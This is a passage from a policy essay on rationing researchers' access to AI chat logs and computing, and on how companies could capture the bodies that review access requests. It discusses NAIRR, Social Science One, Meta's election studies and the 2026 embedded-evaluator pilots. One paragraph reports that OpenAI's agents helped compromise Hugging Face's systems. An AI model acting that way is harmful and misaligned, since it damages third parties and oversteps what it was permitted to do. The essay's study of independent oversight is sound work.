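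Richer institutions can also get around a regional quota by adding a partner from a favoured region. Allen and Taufer describe a related difficulty in a US scheme for states that receive little research funding. Researchers in those states may find it easier to join large computing projects than to lead them. An access body that wanted to widen access could base its quota on where the lead researcher works and check who would hold the data.

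When engineers' time is the main limit, pooling similar requests serves more teams than any ranking rule. Suppose that preparing an extract of crisis conversations takes ten weeks and supplying another team with the same extract takes one. Four teams that applied separately for slightly different extracts would need 40 weeks of work, but if they agreed on one extract they would need 13, and nobody would have to rank them.

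The DSA's ban on sharing data outside an approved project makes it awkward to pool requests, but Coimisiún na Meán sets no limit on the number of researchers in one application. Four teams could apply together if they presented their studies as one project, although one member's commercial tie might then hold up all four. A coordinator could probably also issue four separate requests for the same extract, with the same delivery date.

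A shared extract may contain more data than any one team needs. The researcher who studies teenagers needs users' ages, but the psychiatrist may not, so giving everyone the same fields could fail the test of necessity. The operator of a secure environment could solve this by showing each team only the fields it needs.

Small teams have the most to gain from pooling, since they might never have persuaded a company to build the extract for them alone. But the largest team will tend to do the negotiating, and could end up choosing the fields, the dates and the definition of a crisis conversation. The access body could prevent this by publishing the proposal for the extract and giving other researchers a few weeks to suggest additions.

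### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise unsound proposals but cannot reliably rank the sound ones, an access body might as well draw lots among those that pass the gates. Rankings by panels like those at the Norwegian funders already depend partly on chance. An open draw costs less to run, and lobbying cannot affect the result.

Some research funders have used lotteries to choose among proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. A panel checks that the proposals are viable and could transform their field, and those that pass enter the draw. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to the scheme. Of the 126 who replied, 63% found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% would accept one for other types of grant, and 37% were against.

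Those figures need some caution, because only 39% of the people invited replied and past winners favoured a lottery more than losers did. They also measure whether researchers accept a lottery, not whether it selects better or worse research. Several respondents wanted the funder to remove ineligible proposals and fund outstanding ones before drawing lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation lets panels draw lots only between proposals they cannot separate. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that awards its small grants at random among applications that meet a quality standard.

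Under the DSA, a coordinator could not use a lottery to refuse qualified applicants, but it could use one to decide whom to serve next. Losing would mean a delay, which is easier to accept than missing out on a grant. A voluntary programme such as Anthropic's could use a lottery to decide who gets access at all.

If 30 sound requests compete for ten places in a lottery, each has a one-in-three chance. About 30% of teams that entered three such rounds would still have no place. The body could guarantee a place to any team that had lost twice.

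Rich teams can still gain an advantage in a lottery by submitting more applications. If each application had a 33% chance, a large laboratory that submitted five variations on its project would have about an 87% chance of winning with at least one. Coimisiún na Meán sets no express limit on how many applications a researcher can make, so a lottery would need its own limit, ideally one application per research group in each draw.

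The gates would also still favour well-supported applicants. If 80% of requests from large universities passed and only 40% of those from small ones did, a request from a large university would still be twice as likely to be granted overall after the draw. A lottery stops reviewers' preferences from deciding among sound proposals, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having a data protection officer to help write one. Small charities would benefit more from help before they apply, such as template security plans and an adviser to answer questions, than from a change in the draw.

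### The National AI Research Resource

The best American example of rationing AI resources for researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that NSF launched in January 2024. The only public agency programme in Lavinda's survey of academic access, it gives researchers and teachers computing time, software and credits for commercial models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It doesn't provide chat logs, but it has had to choose between applicants, which the DSA's coordinators so far have not.

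Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, describe the process. An applicant can send in a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers read it in a roughly monthly round, and they consider:

- whether the project fits the programme's focus areas;
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon;
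- whether the technical approach is feasible;
- whether the team needs what NAIRR offers;
- what relevant knowledge and experience the team has;
- whether it has justified the amount it requests.

A committee then matches the selected projects to resources, and may change or cut what they receive if resources are short. Applicants should hear back within three months.

Two of these criteria, readiness and experience, favour established teams. The criterion of need favours less established ones, because a laboratory with its own large computer has a weaker claim. An access body for chat logs could similarly ask whether a team already has another source of the data. NAIRR has also added a start-up track with a two-week review, for projects of up to three months on a single resource. The track is partly meant to let newcomers run the tests they need as evidence for a full proposal.

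A change in focus areas can move applicants up or down without anyone rescoring them. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot listed goals such as controlling bias in models and ensuring they align with societal values and obey safety guarantees, and would consider other subjects "secondarily". By September 2025, according to Michael and Middelkoop, the list began with AI methods for scientific discovery and for better interpretability, security and trust, followed by the use of AI to speed up science. A team that wanted to measure whether chatbots treat immigrants fairly would have fitted the 2024 list directly, but a year later it would have had to present the same study as a question of trust.

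The severity of the shortage is hard to judge. The first round in 2024 supported 35 projects, according to the title of the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), and NSF put the total at over 800 by September 2026. NSF's announcement does not give the number of teams that applied, so the success rate cannot be calculated from it.

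Individual requests can be very large, however. One sample request in Michael and Middelkoop's slides is for 18,000 hours on machines with four graphics processors each, or 72,000 processor-hours. The system offered 48 of those processors, so this project would use about a sixth of their capacity over a year of continuous operation. The slides present the request as an example of poor justification because its calculations don't produce its stated total. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on how much a team could request.

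The supply of computing also depends on the companies that donate it. In September 2025, the slides listed Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's cloud services as "on pause". In January 2026, Ellen Zegura, an NSF official, said the agency would be priced out of the most powerful computing and wanted broad access to the level below, FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reported.

NAIRR's future is more secure than it was, but not settled. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch 2026). The centre will run the national portal, coordinate the providers and support users. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

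The evidence on who benefits comes mostly from older national computing programmes. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the leading research universities made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. If those figures are right, these researchers used only about 20% more time on average than users elsewhere. Most of the concentration therefore comes from who becomes a user, not from how much time each user gets.

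This doesn't prove the rules were unfair, because leading universities also employ a large share of the people who do this kind of research. A fair test would compare applicants with all eligible researchers, and award winners with applicants. If few people at smaller universities apply, the remedy is advice and shorter forms. If they apply but are rejected, NAIRR should reconsider how its reviewers judge readiness and experience. The operations centre could show which it is by publishing the number of applications and awards for each type of institution.

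## How companies could capture the review, and what would limit it

Even a careful ranking of requests can be unfair if the reviewing body has been *captured*, meaning that it has come to serve the companies whose data it governs. This can happen without bribery. If a panel depends on a developer for its budget and hopes to get more data from it next year, its members may unconsciously look a little harder for flaws in a study that could embarrass the developer.

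A company has captured a review if the reviewers would have decided differently about an identical study of a company they did not depend on. A company can take part without capturing the review, as Johnson & Johnson does when it checks feasibility for YODA.

### Seven routes to capture

| Route | What it could do to the psychiatrist's study |
|---|---|
| Funding the body | The developer renews the budget every year, so the panel avoids a quarrel just before renewal |
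| Choosing its members | Most reviewers already believe that chatbots help people in crisis |
| Hiring from it | A reviewer hopes for a job at the developer |
| Deciding what data exists | The developer deletes the logs, or never records which safety settings were active |
| Setting the research agenda | The call for proposals asks why users refuse help, not why newer chatbots stop offering it |
| Delaying | The data arrives after the developer has retired the model |
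| Controlling publication | The developer removes the comparison between two versions as confidential |

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for outside scrutiny of AI models, covers several of these routes. It argues that a developer must give up some control over who the scrutineers are, what they earn, which questions they ask, what they can see, and what happens to their results. It also points out that whoever grants access can in practice veto the whole exercise. It leaves out hiring and a company's choice of what data to record. That choice may be the hardest route to detect, because researchers cannot complain about being refused data that never existed.

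### Evidence from other industries

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, a 2025 review by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, gives the broadest account of how companies influence technology research. Its starting point is that technology companies control the data about their products' effects and also pay for much of the research.

The best evidence comes from older industries. Studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices routinely report better results for those products than other studies do. Scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely than other scientists to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

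Companies could capture the review even if every reviewer were honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company chooses from a varied group of scientists, funds those whose methods tend to suit it, and then leaves them alone. The money leads to publications and promotions, and some of these scientists go on to edit journals and review other people's work. Drug companies did this with treatments for irregular heartbeats by funding researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe. An access body that recruited reviewers by their publication record would bring the same bias into its panel, even if none of them had a current tie to a company.

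A company can also fund good research on causes of the harm other than its own product. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive work on obesity and lack of exercise. The equivalent for chatbots would be a well-funded programme that studied why lonely people seek out chatbots but not how the chatbots respond.

The review's evidence on what data exists comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Four staff members alleged to the US Congress that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenagers but not on the specific posts they saw. Meta's internal research had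 found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without data on the posts, the laboratories cannot test that finding, however well they design their studies.

The review has weaker evidence on how common such influence is in technology research. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others several papers, so these figures do not give a rate of non-disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did find many academics who had failed to declare such ties, which they attributed mostly to lax norms rather than concealment.

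### Social Science One

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It was meant to give researchers Facebook data on elections and democracy while keeping the company out of the selection of projects.

One scheme for sharing Facebook's data with researchers separated the people who knew the company's secrets from the people who published. A commission of senior academics signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook held and decided what researchers could apply for. In exchange, its members gave up the freedom to publish on what they had seen. Other academics answered an open call, and the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, organised peer review of their proposals. The commission chose the winners, who could publish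 without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the projects.

On paper this closed most of the routes to capture, because Facebook did not pay the researchers, choose them or edit their papers. But the company still had to prepare the data, and the researchers waited almost two years for it. Facebook cited privacy law and decided to add random noise to the figures, and designing the noise took time. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to start withdrawing if the data did not arrive by the end of September, but it did not arrive until February 2020.

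Facebook had reason to be cautious so soon after Cambridge Analytica. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an account that it was giving private companies less restricted data for free at the same time. They also quote researchers in the field who thought Facebook wanted good publicity and less political pressure.

The data was also missing about half of the American users it was supposed to cover, an error researchers learned of after several papers had come out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the missing people as users with identified political preferences. According to press reports from 2021, Facebook instead left out users whose politics it could not infer. Either omission could make findings about Americans' political behaviour wrong. There is no sign that the error was deliberate.

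Researchers could not have caught the error by being more careful, because they had no other source to compare the data with. An auditor inside Facebook might have caught it by picking ten American users at random, with their consent, and checking whether the figures included them. If half of all users were missing, the chance of finding all ten would have been 1 in 1,024. An access body could require the same check before the psychiatrist's team begins its analysis.

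### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta then worked more closely with academics on experiments about how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. For example, some users agreed to leave the platforms for a few weeks, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Facebook's algorithm chose.

As safeguards, the academics took no pay from Meta, and the lead academics had the final say over the text of the papers. The team *preregistered* its studies, publishing its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. It also had an outside academic, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the process and report on it.

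Meta still kept a good deal of control. It chose the two academic leads, who already had ties to the company. They could pick their colleagues only from people who had worked with Meta through Social Science One. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and its own staff handled the raw data.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which reduced the amount of it on the platforms, and that the research team did not disclose this when it published. They compare this to fitting filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. Meta may only have wanted a calmer election, but the experiments still tested a version of Facebook with less harmful content than usual. Preregistration could not prevent that, because it constrains the researchers' analysis and not the company's product.

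The other problem is statistical. Among users who left the platforms, votes for Trump fell by 2.6%. The *p*-value was 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5% of the time. After the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the *p*-value rose to 0.076, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so they reported no significant effect. Meta's earlier papers on the benefits of Facebook had used looser standards, in one case a threshold of 0.1. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the objection applies more to the earlier papers than to this one. Still, a reader who compared the two sets would get too favorable a view of Facebook.

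Wagner judged the research rigorous, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for later collaborations.

### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

AI companies now have a version of this arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, partly to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. These embedded evaluators study the safety of models, not the lives of users, so they could not answer the psychiatrist's question. But they see more developer data than any other outsiders, and they have to negotiate the terms of their access with the company.

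Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks in reporting that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. The sources said that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but one said that Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October.

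Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

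A few days later, Anthropic announced a system that fits its reply fairly well. It has three tiers, which Reuters described on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access like that of employees. So far METR is in the third tier and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first.

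On 16 November, OpenAI announced its pilot with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The table gives the terms for four of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
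| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not stated | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

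These terms are better than OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers, which required its written approval before any publication and treated the contract's own terms as confidential. A tester might therefore have been unable to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has now agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a list of what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI declined.

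They still fall well short of an employee's access, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

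Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes this term, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour by models, but OpenAI agreed to one that covers a single large training run. This is a mild case of a company setting the agenda, since METR can still choose its own priorities within the run.

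Both companies selected their evaluators, and neither appears to have held an open call for proposals. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will work with unreleased models. But a qualified group with a reputation for hostility towards the companies has no way to apply, so it never receives a refusal it could appeal.

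Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce goes further and takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace. Personal ties are harder to rule out. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meet the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which are partly unavoidable because few people know how to test these models and many of them have worked together.

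The most worrying evidence comes from a case in which the evaluators' own caution gave OpenAI influence over their report without a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents helped to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI first offered two days on site, eventually allowed six over three visits, and provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The two organisations edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, although they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They told Reuters that they had also considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents.

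Evaluators can still publish awkward findings. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development has raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful models by itself. But redactions can prevent readers from fully checking a report's conclusions, and Transluce warns that its report could lack some of the evidence because of OpenAI's redactions.

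### Testing the safeguards

**A compulsory levy** stops companies from capturing the review through its funding, provided that the law sets the amount. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a milder version, in which the leading AI companies pool money in an assessment fund. If five companies paid equal shares, one that withdrew in protest would take away only a fifth of the budget. But all five could withdraw, and they share interests, such as a broad definition of confidential information. The proposal would also have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, set up the fund.

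The DSA already requires the largest services to pay the European Commission a supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A company that makes no profit therefore pays nothing, which would be an odd result for an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users and heavy research costs. A levy to fund an access body should probably be based on the number of users instead.

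Fixed terms make it harder to keep choosing friendly members. Someone who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it, so each member should serve only once. Staggering the terms also helps. If a body has nine members who serve for three years, and three leave each year, anyone who gained control of the appointments would need two years to choose a majority. The drawback of single terms is that a member whose term is ending needs another job, and the developers are the obvious employers.

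Conflict rules are meant to stop developers from capturing the review through hiring. A reviewer could agree not to work for a developer for a year after judging a request for its data. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A year is a long time in a small job market, and some good reviewers would decline to serve. Bans make sense for shares, salaries and job offers, but disclosure is more realistic for friendships, since a ban would exclude most people who understand the subject.

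Conflict rules can also backfire. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave the evaluators dependent on a single company for access.

Governments have not settled these rules either. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts what independence requirements should apply to outside evaluators of the most powerful models.

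Publishing the reasons for refusals exposes a biased choice of members or a slanted agenda but does not prevent either. Suppose a body refused 12 of 20 requests to study chatbots' harms and 4 of 20 to study their benefits. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The proposals to study harms might have been weaker, so outsiders would need the reasons as well as the counts. Applicants get the reasons under the DSA but may not want to publish them, so the body could publish a short version without names.

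Deadlines stop a company from stalling only if there is a penalty for missing them. Social Science One's funders set a date, and Facebook missed it by months. Approving requests automatically once a deadline passes would be dangerous when they are for private conversations. It would be better to fine a company for each day it delivers late, as the Commission can do under the DSA, and to count the data as delivered only when it is complete and has passed a check like the one with ten users. Otherwise a company could meet the deadline with half of the data. A reviewing body that misses its own deadline could be required to pass the request to another body.

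An appeal can correct a bad refusal without anyone having to prove how the bias arose, so it works against several kinds of capture at once. But it has to go to people other than those who made the refusal. When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of the managers but still part of OpenAI's structure. Under the DSA, a company can ask for mediation, but a refused researcher has no matching right. Appeals also give companies another way to delay, so they need time limits.

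A right to publish blocks the last route in the table if the company cannot define its own exceptions. It would help if the contract listed what the company may redact, an outsider ruled on disputed redactions, and the report marked every gap. METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly meets these conditions because METR can object publicly to a redaction, but nobody outside Anthropic can overrule one.

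A right to publish would not have removed the caution that METR and Redwood Research described, because researchers who need another invitation will still worry about losing it. A legal right of access, such as the one in Article 40 of the DSA, therefore protects candour better than any contract. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define an independent checker as one that the organisation neither pays nor controls, even if the checker works inside its building. They note that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and only later became binding law, so the voluntary pilots may still lead to binding rules.

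None of the seven safeguards prevents a company from deciding what data exists. Preventing this would require a duty to keep certain records for a set period, including a dated list of changes to the model and its safety settings. Such a list would have revealed Meta's 63 temporary measures. Keeping chat logs for longer is harder to justify because it exposes users to more risk. A company might instead keep only counts of common events after deleting the conversations.

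### Capture by governments and established academics

A law that protects an access body from companies can still leave it exposed to political pressure from the government. Ministers could cut the levy, appoint allies or steer the agenda. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government has recently reduced or ended funding for whole areas of research on social media, especially on misinformation. An access body whose priorities changed in the same way would stop approving those studies.

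Governments may also protect a company for their own reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments depend on AI companies for their operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. Ireland is a case to watch, because its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on requests for ChatGPT data while the state collects much of its corporation tax from a few American multinationals. There is no evidence that this has influenced the regulator, but the risk is a reason for several institutions to share the appointments to any new body. If parliament, universities and patients' or consumers' groups each chose three of nine members, none would control a majority. Published reasons and a right to go to court would limit a government's influence as well as a company's.

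Established academics are a less obvious threat to the review because they are usually brought in to guard against company influence. Meta required its election researchers to come from Social Science One, so only people who already had access could get more. Anthropic likewise chose three groups it already knew for its pilot. An access body could repeat this pattern without company pressure, because its most qualified reviewers would be researchers who had already worked with chat logs. They might sincerely believe that only their own methods are sound. They would also benefit from keeping the data rare, because a paper based on logs that nobody else has is easier to publish.

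Single terms help here too, and so does hiding applicants' names. A body could give some seats to people from outside the field, as Vivli does with its lay member, although they would find it hard to overrule a statistician on a question of method. A simpler rule would reduce the advantage directly by letting any other approved team use an extract, on the same security terms, a year after the company built it for the first team. The psychiatrist would have time to publish first, and a newcomer who suspected a mistake could then check the work.
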